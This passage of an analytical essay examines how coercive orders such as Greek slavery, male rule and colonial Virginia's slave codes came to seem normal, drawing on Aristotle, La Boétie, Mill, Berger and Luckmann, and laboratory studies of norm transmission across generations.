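# How Coercive Social Orders Become Normal and Invisible Across Generations

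## What it means for coercion to become normal

A coercive order is a lasting social arrangement in which force, threats or the lack of any alternative keep some people in subordinate positions. Slavery, serfdom, caste and dictatorship are examples. Many such orders outlived the people who imposed them, and those born into them often saw them as part of ordinary life. Normalisation is the process by which people come to treat an arrangement as usual and stop asking anyone to justify it. Naturalisation goes further, making the arrangement seem as unalterable as a fact of nature. An arrangement is invisible when people do not think of it as something chosen that could be different.

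An institution is a shared, lasting pattern of who does what that people experience as a fact outside themselves. A norm is a rule of conduct that people expect one another to follow and punish one another for breaking, if only with disapproval. Legitimation consists of the explanations and justifications that make an institution seem right to people who did not found it. For example, marriage is an institution, the rule that a wife should obey her husband has been a norm within it, and the claim that obedience suits her nature is an example of legitimation.

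### Slavery in classical Greece

In Athens at the time of Socrates, Plato and Aristotle, most households had at least one slave, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Three Philosophers on Slavery*. The best-known defence of slavery is in Aristotle's *Politics*, written around 350 BC, which discusses it as part of household management, alongside property. Aristotle says that a ship's pilot has a lifeless instrument in the rudder and a living one in the look-out man, and that a slave is likewise a living possession who belongs wholly to his master. Modern scholars have kept this account of the slave as property, as *Greek Slavery from Domination to Property and Back Again* points out, but have dropped his idea that some people are slaves by nature.

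Aristotle argues by analogy that some people are better off having a master. He holds that in anything made up of parts, one part rules and another obeys, and the ruled part benefits. His examples are the soul ruling the body, humans ruling tame animals, and men ruling women. He thinks some people stand to others as the body stands to the soul, because bodily work is the best they can do. In his view, they gain from having a master because they can follow reasoning when someone else supplies it but have none of their own.

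Aristotle was answering people who, he reports, thought the rule of master over slave was contrary to nature. They held that only law separated the slave from the free man, and that the distinction was therefore unjust. Public Seminar's *What Did Aristotle Think About Slavery* attributes the view that slavery is conventional to other teachers in Athens. But Aristotle names none of these opponents and does not say how many people agreed with them, and their case is known only through his attempt to refute it. Tales of Times Forgotten's *Did Abolitionism Exist in Ancient Greece and Rome?* (2019) notes that no text by any of them survives from classical Greece.

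Aristotle concedes a good deal to the critics of slavery. War captives became slaves under a convention that the victors own whatever they take, and he grants that the war may have been unjust and that the captives may include people of the highest rank. He also admits that slaves often have the bodies of free men and that good parents do not always produce good children. Given these concessions, neither capture, physique nor parentage could show that a particular slave in Athens was a slave by nature.

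Scholars still dispute what Aristotle meant by a natural slave. *Rethinking Natural Slavery in Aristotle* (Borçin, 2024) rejects two rival readings. Jill Frank and Richard Bodéüs trace the slave's weak reason to habit and education, which would make it curable, while other scholars think Aristotle saw the slave as subhuman. Borçin argues that Aristotle meant a human being with an inborn and permanent defect, since he says that some people are marked out for subjection from birth. Wayne Ambler, whom Borçin quotes, doubts that the requirements are coherent, because the slave has to be human and yet as far below his master as a beast, and to have no craft and yet be useful. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Aristotle's Defense of Slavery* (2019) makes a simpler objection, that Aristotle mistook the effects of slavery for the nature of the enslaved. A theory with this many problems is a poor guide to what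 other Greeks thought, and there is evidence that many of them thought quite differently.

### Usual, right, unalterable, unnoticed

A social order can be called normal in four senses. It may be usual, in that most people live with it. People may think it right. They may think it unalterable, whether or not they think it right. Or they may not notice it as an arrangement at all, and so never ask whether it is right or could change. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called this last condition doxa. A census could establish that an order is normal in the first sense but not in the other three, which depend on what people think.

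Slavery was usual in ancient Greece, but it is much less clear whether the Greeks thought it right. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Shame and Necessity* (1993) that on the whole they did not. He wrote, in a passage quoted in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, that "considerations of justice and injustice were immobilised" by what the Greeks saw as social and economic necessity. As the London Review of Books reviewer explains his argument, the Greeks, apart from Aristotle, did not generally approve of slavery as just. They regarded enslavement as a great calamity for the person enslaved, and a few called it unjust outright, but they accepted it because they could not imagine how the civilised life they valued could go on without slaves. Williams also cites an ancient line, reproduced in Philobiblon's *A moral test*, that contradicts Aristotle: "no one was ever born a slave by nature",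 and chance alone has enslaved the body.

On this account, people can think an order unchangeable without thinking it right. Even Aristotle's text shows a trace of this attitude. He remarks that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre by themselves. He understood that slavery depended on a need for labour, but he took that need as fixed. The Science Museum's *Slavery in the Ancient Greek World* describes his picture of automation as an unrealisable fantasy.

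Some people recognized slavery as a human arrangement. Jurists attacked the enslavement of captives, and the unnamed opponents said explicitly that the whole distinction between slave and free was created by law. But the sources do not show anyone treating abolition as a practical proposal.

The Bryn Mawr Classical Review calls Williams's defence of the Greeks feeble, because they went on accepting a practice they acknowledged to be unjust. The London Review of Books raises the charge of bad faith but observes that it would apply equally to modern societies, which tolerate arrangements they can recognise as unjust because they see no easy way to change them. These objections concern how much blame the Greeks deserve, not whether Williams describes their attitudes accurately. His choice of evidence is a more damaging problem, since he relies mainly on Homer and the tragedians, and the London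 reviewer asks why he passes over historians and orators. A character who grieves on stage for lost freedom shows that an audience could understand the grief, but not what the average slaveholder believed, still less what his slaves believed. The distinction between thinking slavery right and thinking it unalterable is therefore well attested for some Greek writers and a reasonable guess for everyone else.

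An argument that changes one of these attitudes may not affect another. A moral argument might persuade someone who thinks slavery is just, but someone who already thinks it a calamity, and believes that no city could live without it, has to see that a city can. People may also combine these attitudes. 1000-Word Philosophy recounts that slaveholders in the United States before the Civil War adopted much of Aristotle's case. They defended slavery as necessary to a leisured aristocracy and also as right, claiming that it benefited the enslaved and that black people were inherently less rational.

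### La Boétie on custom

Étienne de La Boétie's *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* gave an early and influential answer to the question of how people come to accept an order that someone once had to impose. He probably wrote it in 1548, when he was about eighteen, though scholars still argue over how much his friend Montaigne influenced the text.

La Boétie points out that a tyrant has only two eyes, two hands and one body. His spies, soldiers and revenue all come from the people he rules, and if they stopped supplying them, he would fall without a fight. Cowardice might explain why two men, or ten, give way to one, but not why a million do. La Boétie concludes that the subjects have lost the desire to be free. Since he believes that nature made everyone free and equal, he tries to discover how they lost it.

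Étienne de La Boétie argues that the people who first lose their freedom submit because they are forced or deceived, while later generations obey willingly because they have known nothing else and regard the condition they were born into as natural. He therefore calls custom the first reason for voluntary servitude. In his example, the Spartan lawgiver Lycurgus raised two dogs from one litter, one in the kitchen and one in the hunting field. When he put a bowl of soup and a hare in front of them, each dog ran to what it was used to. La Boétie adds that people born during a night six months long would not miss the sun unless someone told them about it. Eventually, subjects come to believe that their fathers always lived this way, and they conclude from this that their masters have a right to own them.

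La Boétie supports this explanation with a handful of classical anecdotes, and one about dogs cannot show how often whole peoples forget freedom. The explanation also leaves out anyone who has known freedom. A captive sold in Athens remembered another life, so force can explain his obedience but ignorance of alternatives cannot. La Boétie also offers causes other than custom. He describes at length how rulers used feasts, games and religious show to keep people obedient. He says that after a rebellion in Sardis, Cyrus of Persia opened brothels, taverns and public games there and never needed to send in an army.

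A larger difficulty is that La Boétie's remedy doesn't account for a coordination problem he noticed himself. He tells subjects that they need only resolve to serve no more. Yet he also says that there are always a few people who never grow used to the yoke. Under the Ottoman sultan, who kept the number of educated people small, he says they achieved nothing because they were "not known to one another". A private resolution doesn't help a person in that position, because he needs to know that others will refuse with him and has no safe way to find out.

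### Mill on what seems natural

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill answered people who took the universality of male rule as proof of its merit. He argued that a practice's universality is evidence in its favour only if people adopted it after comparing it with alternatives. Nobody had ever tried the alternatives to male rule, he said, so its long survival did not show that it was good. In his view, male rule began because men were physically stronger, and the law later turned that advantage into a legal right.

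Mill's opponents could answer that male rule differed from slavery or despotism because it was natural. Mill responded that every form of domination has appeared natural to those who held it. He cites Aristotle, the slaveholders of the American South, the theorists of absolute monarchy and the feudal nobility, and thinks that feudal rule seemed hardly less natural to the people beneath it. He wrote that "everything which is usual appears natural". His best support is a comparison of what different societies found natural. Foreigners from distant countries found it almost incredible that a queen reigned in England. The English saw nothing odd in a queen, but thought it unnatural for women to be soldiers or members of parliament. In feudal times, however, people had not thought war and politics unnatural for women of the privileged classes. People's sense of what is natural is weak evidence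 about nature if it changes with local habit. The comparison does not prove that the sexes have no natural differences, but Mill's argument does not depend on proving that.

He is less reliable on Aristotle, who he says held his opinion on slavery "without doubt or misgiving". Aristotle's concessions to critics of slavery in *Politics* are evidence against that. They also show that an order can continue undisturbed even when it has critics and a defender grants them several points.

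Mill explains how subordination reaches the mind more specifically than La Boétie does. He argues that other masters relied on fear to keep their slaves obedient, but men wanted women's affection as well as their obedience, so they used education to secure both. Girls learned from their earliest years that the ideal woman submits and lives for others. A wife depended on her husband for every privilege and pleasure, and could seek social standing only through him, so being attractive to men became the main aim of a girl's upbringing. Mill asks the reader to imagine young serfs raised to see a lord's personal favour as the great prize of life. He thinks nearly everyone would then have believed that serfs and lords were different by nature.

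Mill gives several replies to the objection that women accepted their position without complaint. Many did complain. Women had published protests for as long as they had been able to publish, and thousands had recently petitioned Parliament for the vote. Nobody could know how many more silently wanted the same. Wives seldom used the laws against violent husbands because the courts then returned them to the husband's power, and a complaint was likely to bring worse treatment. Mill also argues that people under a long-established power begin by objecting to its abuses, never to the power itself. The first commons whom Simon de Montfort summoned to Parliament wanted relief from arbitrary taxes and from the king's officers, and had no thought of dictating to the king.

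These replies support different conclusions. If upbringing had shaped women's minds, then much of their acceptance was sincere, whatever its origin, but if fear of reprisal kept them silent, much of it was feigned. Both could be true of different women, or of one woman at different times, and sincere and feigned acceptance look alike from the outside.

### Three readings of a quiet population

A population that obeys without protest may believe in the order, be resigned to it, or be hiding its objections. La Boétie describes all three without distinguishing them. Some of the subjects he writes about regard servitude as natural, some "think they are obliged to suffer", and some hate it but are isolated from one another. What we should expect people to say and do when circumstances change depends on which explanation is right.

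| Reading | What people privately think | What would favour this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The order is right, or fitting for people like them | They defend it to those they trust, and keep to its rules after the penalties end |
| Resignation | The order is bad, but nobody can change it | They admit their dislike when asked in safety, yet act only once change looks possible |
| Concealment | The order is bad, and it is dangerous to say so | What they say varies with who is listening, and they act once the danger lifts |

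Obedience without protest is about equally likely under each of the three explanations, so it does not by itself support one over another. This is why Mill's point about violent husbands is so important. He saw that when people are punished for complaining, their silence is no evidence of consent.

Guaranteeing anonymity would help distinguish belief from resignation and fear, because both resigned and fearful people could then admit that they dislike the order. Resignation is harder to distinguish from concealment. News that a similar order has fallen elsewhere should prompt opposition from people who had thought change impossible, while safety from punishment, with no new prospect of success, should prompt it from people who had been afraid. But these two changes tend to happen together, because a weakening ruler punishes less and also looks easier to defeat. Testimony gathered after a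 ruler has fallen can also mislead, because people who once hid their objections to him may now be hiding their former support. Even good evidence of belief does not settle Mill's question, since a sincere belief may come from an upbringing designed to instil it.

In a later book of *Politics*, Borçin reports, Aristotle advises slave owners to offer all their slaves the prospect of freedom as an incentive. Frank takes the advice as a sign that a slave's nature can change. It also suggests that Aristotle expected slaves to want freedom, since the promise of it motivates only people who would rather be free. He therefore did not count on slaves agreeing with his argument that slavery was good for some of them. This is slight evidence that Greek slaves did not believe their enslavement was right, though it reflects only the view of a man writing for masters. It can't settle whether they were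 resigned or concealing their objections, because a slave who had given up on slavery ever ending and a slave who secretly hated it would both have worked for their own release.

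## How one generation's habits become the next generation's facts

La Boétie credited custom with keeping later generations obedient, but he did not explain how it does so. The sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann set out the steps in *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966). They imagine one person with a habit, add a second person, and then suppose the two have children. They admit that the case is unlikely, since most parents inherit the world they pass on. But it isolates what changes when the people living under a rule are no longer the people who made it.

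### From habit to rule

Any repeated action settles into a pattern, which saves effort. A man alone on a desert island could build a matchstick canoe in a hundred ways. Once he has a routine, he stops choosing among them, though he still knows that he created the routine.

A second person, B, then arrives from a different society and shares no rules with A. Each watches the other. A sees B repeat an action, assumes the same motive each time and begins to expect the action. He supposes that B is forming expectations of him too. If B usually prepares the food, A learns B's part and fits his own to it. Each can now predict the other, so neither has to treat the other's next move as a surprise or a danger. For Berger and Luckmann, an institution assigns actions to types of person, and two people are too few to make up types, so A and B have only the beginnings of an institution.

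At this stage, A and B still remember how the arrangement started and could easily change or drop it. Their children have no such memory and find it already in place. A young child can't tell a social rule from a natural fact, and takes a thing's name to be part of the thing. The parents experienced the routine as "There we go again", but their children learn it as "This is how these things are done". Parents who keep telling their children this often come to believe it themselves.

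Nobody has to deceive anyone for this to happen. It is the naturalisation described in the previous section, and Berger and Luckmann think it happens to some extent in every society, with harmless rules as well as cruel ones.

### Why heirs need reasons and penalties

According to Berger and Luckmann, legitimation begins when an institution passes to people who don't remember why its rules were made. The founders can recall their reasons, but their children know them only by hearsay. Someone therefore has to give the children reasons for the rules, and those reasons have to be consistent because the children will compare what they hear. They need these reasons even though the institution seems more solid to them than it did to its founders.

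They add that once no one cares about a practice's real origin, people can replace one justification with another without changing the practice. In their example, hunters tell of a man who killed a wild animal with his bare hands, and later generations retell the killing as the deed of a god. This may help explain why Aristotle could concede so much to the critics of slavery without any visible effect on slavery. Refuting one defence of a practice does little to weaken the practice if most people never relied on that defence or can easily find another.

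Inherited rules also need penalties, because people are more likely to break rules set by others than rules they helped to make. Children have to be taught to obey, and adults kept in line. But Berger and Luckmann expect that if upbringing succeeds, most people will follow the rules without considering alternatives, so the authorities can punish rarely and selectively. The few who break the rules look wicked, mad or ignorant to their neighbours, who then see no reason to think about what the offenders were proposing.

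The story of A and B fits coercive orders imperfectly, because A and B made their rules together and neither captured the other. The founding generation of a slave society includes both masters and captives. Both know that people made the arrangement, because they saw it happen, but the captives can't undo it. They may hand down the memory of another life. On Berger and Luckmann's account, both that memory and the masters' version of events will become hearsay to the captives' grandchildren, but they don't explain which one the grandchildren will believe.

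It also does not show how well a rule survives being passed on. A few laboratory experiments, beginning in 1961, tried to measure this.

### Replacing a group one member at a time

A stationary point of light in a completely dark room seems to move. In the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif found that when people say aloud how far it moves, their estimates drift towards those of the people around them, even when those people are secretly working with the experimenter and give absurdly high figures. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell (1961) used this effect to model generations. They planted confederates in a group to establish an exaggerated estimate, then replaced the members one by one with people who knew nothing of the plan, counting each replacement as a generation.

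*Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (MacNeil and Sherif, 1976) describes the strongest version of Jacobs and Campbell's experiment, in which the first group had one real participant and three people planted by the experimenters. The plants said 15 or 16 inches, while people left to themselves said about 4. The norm decayed sharply towards the natural figure in every version, although Jacobs and Campbell had thought that one planted so firmly might last undiminished. The number of plants made little clear difference. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008), however, reports significant traces of the norm for about four or five generations after the last plant had left. Jacobs and Campbell attributed the decay to each newcomer guessing a little lower than the people he learned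 from, before the next newcomer learned from him in turn.

MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the planted norm had been too strange to last. They considered a norm more arbitrary the further it was from the one newcomers would form by themselves under present conditions. Most norms also tolerate some variation, and the range they allow is their width. Jacobs and Campbell's confederates had kept their judgments within a range of about an inch, while unprompted judgments spread over about seven. MacNeil and Sherif therefore made all their norms seven inches wide and varied how far they were from the natural one.

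The participants were boys of 16 to 19 who did not know one another. The experimenters told them that military and space programmes needed to know how accurately people could judge a moving light. In each group of four, every member gave 30 judgments, and after a five-minute rest a new member replaced one of the four. Groups without plants settled on estimates of 2 to 8 inches. Three plants gave estimates of 9 to 15 inches in the moderately arbitrary condition and 15 to 21 inches in the extreme condition. Both norms took hold at first, and more than 90% of all judgments fell within the plants' range while at least two plants remained. With one plant left, the share was still 97% for the moderate norm but had fallen to 79% for the extreme one. The table shows what happened after the last plant left.

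| Generation without plants | Moderate norm: judgments within range | Moderate norm: median (inches) | Extreme norm: judgments within range | Extreme norm: median (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 11.2 | 63% | 16.5 |
| 2 | 83% | 10.5 | 28% | 12.5 |
| 3 | 74% | 10.2 | 18% | 10.5 |
| 4 | 72% | 9.5 | 5% | 7.7 |
| 5 | 65% | 10.0 | 2% | 7.5 |
| 6 | 37% | 8.2 | 1% | 6.5 |
| 7 | 37% | 8.1 | 1% | 7.0 |
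| 8 | 27% | 7.5 | 2% | 6.0 |

Each new "generation" here replaces one member in four, so a complete turnover of the group takes four steps. Over the three steps from the first generation to the fourth, the moderate norm fell from 91% to 72%, keeping an average of about 92% of its strength each time (the cube root of 72/91). The extreme norm fell from 63% to 5%, keeping about 43% each time. At these rates, the moderate norm would keep about 73% of its strength over a complete turnover, and the extreme norm about 3%.

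The fourth generation may point to another reason. If the longest-serving member left each time, as is usual in this design, it was the first group in which nobody had sat with a plant. Its members had learned the moderate norm only from people who had themselves been newcomers, yet 72% of their judgments still fell within it. They believed they were estimating the movement of a light and had no way of knowing that the experimenters had chosen the answer. The extreme norm had mostly disappeared by then. It had dropped to 18% while one member who had heard a plant was still in the room. From the fourth generation on, the groups that began at 12 inches gave higher estimates than those that began at 18.

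These rates are only rough guides, because each condition had just two groups and one stubborn newcomer could shift the figures considerably. The moderate norm also did not lose a steady 8% at each step. At that rate, about 53% of judgments would still have been inside the range in the eighth generation, but only 27% were. Much of the shortfall comes from the step between the fifth and sixth generations. The difference between the two norms is still large enough to take seriously. The study is weaker evidence for MacNeil and Sherif's explanation of Jacobs and Campbell's result. MacNeil and Sherif changed both the distance to the light and the width of the norm from Jacobs and Campbell's experiment, and they did not vary the width within their own.

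In an experiment recounted by MacNeil and Sherif, Karl Weick and David Gilfillan (1971) found that some arbitrary rules do not decay. Three men, forbidden to communicate, each chose a number from 0 to 10 and tried to make the three add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would have worked. The experimenters assigned some groups an easy procedure and others a difficult one, explained the assigned procedure to each newcomer, and ran the game for 11 generations. The groups with difficult procedures had switched to easier ones by the fourth generation. Those with easy procedures kept them to the end, although other procedures would have been just as easy.

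MacNeil and Sherif count this as confirmation of their result, but it also qualifies that result. The easy procedures were arbitrary too, since others would have worked as well, and they lasted because nothing drew the players away from them. A norm decays when newcomers have a reason to prefer another, whether because of what they see for themselves or because the rule is complicated to follow. People at the bottom of a coercive order usually have a stronger reason than either. If inheritance alone sustained such an order, we would expect it to decay as the difficult procedures did, so orders that lasted for centuries must have had other support.

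MacNeil and Sherif's examples from outside the laboratory support the same conclusion. Enlisted men in the United States Army once addressed officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). Old soldiers taught the custom to wartime conscripts with some success, but a year into the war hardly anyone used it. The conscripts came from a society without such honorifics, and some of them could hope to become officers. English spelling is at least as arbitrary, since it came largely from Norman scribes who wrote English sounds by French rules, but people who find it awkward still use it. Dictionaries and schoolteachers reinforce it, and unconventional spelling is harder to read.

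### What slows the decay

In *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence* (1977), the sociologist Lynne Zucker used the moving light to test whether an official setting makes a norm last longer. The Open University's *Making decisions* describes the three settings she compared. In each, a newcomer sat with an "experienced" partner who answered first. The original partner was a plant, who left after 30 judgments. The newcomer then became the experienced partner, and another newcomer came in. In the first setting, Zucker did not mention any organisation. In the second, she told participants to think of themselves as members of the same organisation. In the third, she also created an official post, "light operator", whose holder pressed the button to start the experiment, and the post passed from the plant to the first real participant.

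People passed on the exaggerated judgment more strongly when they thought they belonged to one organisation, and more strongly still when there was an official post. Zucker also found that groups in the more official settings resisted later attempts to change their judgment. The official's task was to press a button, which does not help anyone see how far a light has moved. On this evidence, a title can slow the decay that Jacobs and Campbell found, even when it carries no penalty and no obvious expertise.

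Mesoudi and Whiten interpret the experiment as a sign that people conform most readily within their own group. This explains the second version well, but not why a title should add to the effect of membership. Alternatively, participants may have thought the light operator was better informed. Zucker lists this among the competing interpretations of such findings in a later review, *Institutional Theories of Organization* (1987). If it is correct, the newcomers were making a reasonable inference about who knew more, and anyone could have weakened the norm by showing that the operator knew nothing special.

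Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, trace the idea behind Zucker's experiment to Berger and Luckmann. For her, as for them, an institution is something the members of a group take for granted as effective and necessary. Zucker complains that earlier theories were circular because they used persistence both to define institutions and to detect them, so institutions persisted by definition. She avoided this by first varying how official the setting was, then measuring how long the norm lasted.

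She disagrees, though, with Berger and Luckmann's view that sanctions are needed to keep people who inherit an institution in line. In her 1987 review, she argues that using sanctions implies that people have attractive alternatives, and that it tends to weaken an institution. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, since Berger and Luckmann also regard punishment as a supplement, needed only where an institution has not fully taken hold. But her argument, unlike theirs, brings out how punishment can weaken a coercive order. A lord who flogs runaway serfs in public deters some of the onlookers, but also reminds all of them that people run away. We can't tell from her light experiment which effect is stronger, because nobody in the three versions she compared faced a penalty.

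Later experiments looked at what the older members of a group say to newcomers. In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving* (2004), Baum, Richerson and colleagues paid groups of four students to solve anagrams and replaced one student every 12 minutes. The group had to agree each time on a red anagram, worth 10 cents to each member, or a blue one, worth 25 cents but followed by a compulsory pause. An anagram took about a minute, so with a three-minute pause blue earned each member roughly 6 cents a minute and red earned 10, although blue looked better at first sight. All six groups with the three-minute pause strongly preferred red by the fourth generation.

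Older members of every group began instructing newcomers almost at once. They had a motive, since the group couldn't proceed until the newcomer agreed. Most of what they said was accurate, but some of it was false in a way that favoured the group's habit, such as the claim that the pauses lasted five minutes. Commands to choose red without any explanation were the rarest kind of instruction. False claims made up 10% of the rules given to newcomers under the two- and three-minute pauses, where traditions were stronger, and 4% under the one-minute pause, where they were weak. Baum and colleagues suggest that the exaggerations helped bring newcomers into line, but they did not record how much newcomers resisted, so this is a guess. The pattern resembles what Berger and Luckmann describe, in which explanations appear when the first people who need them arrive, and drift away from the facts. In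 this case, however, the tradition usually served the newcomer's interest as well.

An experiment by the economists Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher (2003), which Mesoudi and Whiten review, involved something closer to a conflict of interest. Paired players who could not communicate earned money only if both chose the same one of two options. One option paid the first player more, and the other paid the second player more. Some pairs could see what all earlier pairs had chosen and earned. Others received advice from the pair before them on what to choose and why. Successive pairs who received advice kept to one option, and so to the same unequal split, for long periods broken by short bursts of change. Choices kept fluctuating among pairs who saw only the record.

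### Stakes, force and a childhood

The participants in these experiments had little at stake. MacNeil and Sherif say their task did not engage the self as politics or religion does, and they expect attitudes on those subjects to last for generations even after they become harmful. People who profit from a rule will defend it harder than anyone defends a guess about a light, but people who suffer under it will also try harder to escape it, so the laboratory rates could be too low or too high for a real order.

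In 1983, Chester Insko and colleagues published the experiment that comes closest to a coercive order. Groups made and traded paper models, and experimenters replaced a member of each group about every 20 minutes. In one condition the groups traded freely, and in the other a more powerful group could confiscate what the others had made. Mesoudi and Whiten report that the coercive societies produced and earned significantly less because of strikes, slowdowns and sabotage. Replacing the members had evidently not made them accept confiscation as a fact of life. The experimenters counted how often participants talked about strikes and sabotage, and newcomers could easily have picked up that talk from existing members along with the rules of trade. But the participants had grown up outside the experiment, with their own ideas about taking what others have made, and they would go home afterwards.

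The hardest feature of a real order to reproduce in a laboratory is its influence on what newcomers already believe. Newcomers to the dark-room experiment arrive with perceptions that the plants have not influenced, and the norm gradually shifts towards those perceptions. A child born into a caste or a plantation has no such independent starting point, because the order has shaped much of what the child has seen. In other studies, also reviewed by Mesoudi and Whiten, people passed stories along a chain. The stories gradually changed to fit what people already believed, and in two of the studies they moved towards existing gender stereotypes. When newcomers' prior beliefs come from the order itself, the kind of small corrections that wore down the planted norms in the laboratory may instead restore the order.

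## How law and property move force out of sight

Inheritance alone probably would not sustain a coercive order for centuries. Such orders usually also depend on force, yet later observers may see too little violence to explain the obedience around them. This is partly because a threat can control people without anyone carrying it out.

### A threat nobody tests

Suppose a person gains 10 by breaking a rule but has a one-half chance of receiving a penalty of 100. The expected penalty is 50, so breaking the rule leaves the person 40 worse off on average. Nobody breaks it, and the authorities never punish anyone. A visitor would see no punishments and might conclude that people obeyed because they approved of the rule.

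Counting punishments can even rank two societies in the wrong order. If the chance of punishment is only one in twenty, the expected penalty falls to 5, which is less than the gain from breaking the rule. In a population of 1,000, everyone now breaks it and the authorities punish about 50 people. By that count, this society looks harsher than the first, although its members are freer to do as they like.

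Now suppose that the authorities in the first society stop punishing people and tell no one. Nobody has been breaking the rule, so nobody finds out, and people keep obeying until some break it out of desperation or by mistake and go unpunished. Suppose people start out 90% sure that the authorities still punish half of all offences, and see a 10% chance that they punish none. After five unpunished offences, they would put the chance of punishment at about 11%, which is still just enough to deter them. After a sixth, they would put it at about 6%, which is too low to deter them. Obedience that rests only on fear can last long after the threat has ended and then collapse quickly.

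In real societies, the gain from breaking a rule varies from person to person. A slave who valued freedom at 60 would run away in this example, so a real threat usually leaves some trace. Rulers also have to make sure people know the punishment even if they have never seen it carried out. In colonial Virginia, the assembly had its slave code read aloud at every church door twice a year, so that no slave could have "pretense of ignorance".

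### Virginia, 1661 to 1705

English servants in Virginia owed their masters a fixed number of years' work, and runaways had to make up lost time by serving longer. In March 1661, in an act printed in the compilation *Virginia Slave and Indenture Laws*, the assembly required English servants who ran away with "negroes who are incapable of makeing satisfaction by addition of time" to make up their companions' lost time too. The companions already served for life and had no time to add. The next year's act, in House of Russell's *Virginia Statutes on Slaves and Servants*, calls the black runaways slaves. For each one who died or disappeared, the English runaways together owed 4,500 pounds of tobacco or four years' service. Planters were evidently already holding Africans for life, and the legislators treated this as a known fact.

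In December 1662, Virginia's assembly acknowledged that "some doubts have arrisen" over whether a child whom an Englishman fathered with a black woman was slave or free. Under English common law, a child usually took the father's status. The assembly instead made every child born in the colony bond or free "only according to the condition of the mother" (*Negro womens children to serve according to the condition of the mother*, Encyclopedia Virginia).

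Before 1662, a court might have had to ask who a child's father was and whether he was free, but afterwards it needed to know only who the mother was, which people seldom disputed. A planter who fathered a child with a woman he owned now owned the child too, and all planters could replace their workers through births. According to Milestone Documents' *Virginia's Act XII*, owning workers for life was becoming more attractive because fewer English servants came after 1660, and because new arrivals lived longer, which began to make a worker for life worth the higher price. These changes gave planters a motive, but they do not prove that the legislators acted on it.

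Some people also thought that baptism might free a slave. In 1667, according to *Virginia Slave Laws, 1660s*, the assembly considered baptised children "that are slaves by birth" and ruled that baptism did not free them. Five years earlier, it had needed an act to settle which children were slaves by birth, but now it used the phrase as an ordinary description. In Berger and Luckmann's account, it takes a second generation to turn a habit into a fact, but here the same assembly did so in five years, at least on paper.

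In 1705, the assembly combined its older rules with some new ones in the code reproduced in Encyclopedia Virginia's *An act concerning Servants and Slaves*. Anyone brought into the colony who had not been a Christian in their native country became a slave, even if they converted later. The code exempted Turks and Moors from friendly states and people who could prove they had been free in a Christian country. Slaves who had been to England remained slaves unless they could prove they had been freed there. Children still took their mother's status, free or enslaved. The assembly had now ruled out conversion, travel to England and a free father as possible arguments for freedom.

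It also distinguished more sharply between white servants and slaves. White servants could take complaints of ill-treatment to a justice of the peace, and a master who whipped a white Christian servant naked without a justice's order owed the servant 40 shillings. Slaves had neither protection. If a slave resisted "correction" and died from it, the master went free "as if such incident had never happened".

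In the same year, the assembly declared slaves to be real estate (*Virginia Laws on Slavery and Servitude*). Once people counted as property, officials could use force against them while appearing only to return something to its owner. Under the code, a justice could order up to 39 lashes for a captured runaway and hand him to a constable. Constables then passed him from one to the next towards home, each giving a receipt for him on delivery.

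### What the enslaved lost

Ownership is a poor description of what the slave lost. EBSCO's *Slavery and Social Death by Orlando Patterson* explains that Patterson, a sociologist, thought scholars of slavery paid too much attention to property. In his 1982 book, he called the slave's loss natal alienation. A slave was "denied all claims on, and obligations to, his parents and living blood relations", and was also cut off from his ancestors and from any heritage he might pass on to his children.

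The Virginia statutes fit this description closely. Children inherited their mother's status, so a free man's child by an enslaved woman was born a slave. In 1705, the assembly ordered churchwardens to seize and sell any horses, cattle and hogs that slaves owned, which took away property that parents could have left to their children. Slaves needed a written pass to leave their plantation, and no planter could knowingly let someone else's slave stay more than four hours without the owner's permission. Visiting a husband or a mother on another plantation therefore depended on a master's goodwill.

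Berger and Luckmann left open whose account of the founding the captives' grandchildren will believe. Natal alienation bears on this question because, if masters can separate children from their parents and grandparents, fewer people are left to tell those children the captives' version.

However, enslaved people were not necessarily isolated. In *Social Death and Political Life in the Study of Slavery*, the historian Vincent Brown describes the death of a woman aboard the slave ship *Hudibras* in 1786. The other captives had admired her as an orator and singer, and a small political tumult broke out when the crew forced the women below before they could see her buried at sea. These captives had lost their families, but they had already formed new ties strong enough to fight over. Patterson's concept describes enslaved people's standing in the eyes of their enslavers, and Brown's example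 shows why we should not infer from it what they felt or remembered.

### How a dividing line gains defenders

The American sociologist Charles Tilly, in *Durable Inequality* (1998), asked why large inequalities so often follow paired categories, such as black and white or citizen and foreigner, when individuals differ in so many other ways. Wright (1999), in *Metatheoretical Foundations of Charles Tilly's Durable Inequality*, reconstructs his answer. People who control a valuable resource have to know whom to trust and whom to exclude. A distinction that everyone recognises makes this easier, so organisations that use one tend to do well and crowd out others, without anyone having to plan it.

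Tilly thought that four mechanisms keep these lines in place. *Past and Future Inequalities* (Tilly, 2001) briefly defines two of them. Exploitation occurs when people who control a resource get others to work with it but withhold part of the value those workers add. Before 1848, for example, citizens of several Swiss cantons drew rents and taxes from noncitizen farmers and craftsmen in neighbouring territories. Opportunity hoarding occurs when a group keeps a resource for its own members, as when merchants from one ethnic and religious group control a trade in spices. *Errors, Durable and Otherwise* (Tilly, 2000), his reply to critics, also counts inherited wealth as a form of hoarding.

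The other two mechanisms, emulation and adaptation, make the line part of ordinary life. Emulation means copying a familiar division from elsewhere. A firm that hires men as bosses and women as workers, for instance, copies a hierarchy its staff know from home. Adaptation means that people on both sides of the line work out daily routines to get by. Wright explains that a division people meet everywhere comes to look inevitable, which is the naturalisation that Mill attributed to habit.

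Tilly adds that many people who did not create a division, including some of its victims, later "acquire stakes" in it. The Virginia code of 1705 gave such a stake to a wide range of people who owned no slaves, and penalised officials who did not cooperate.

| Who | What they gained or risked under the 1705 code |
|---|---|
| Anyone who caught a runaway | 200 pounds of tobacco if the runaway was ten miles or more from home, 100 if between five and ten |
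| Anyone who reported a planter for letting another owner's slave stay too long | 150 pounds of tobacco |
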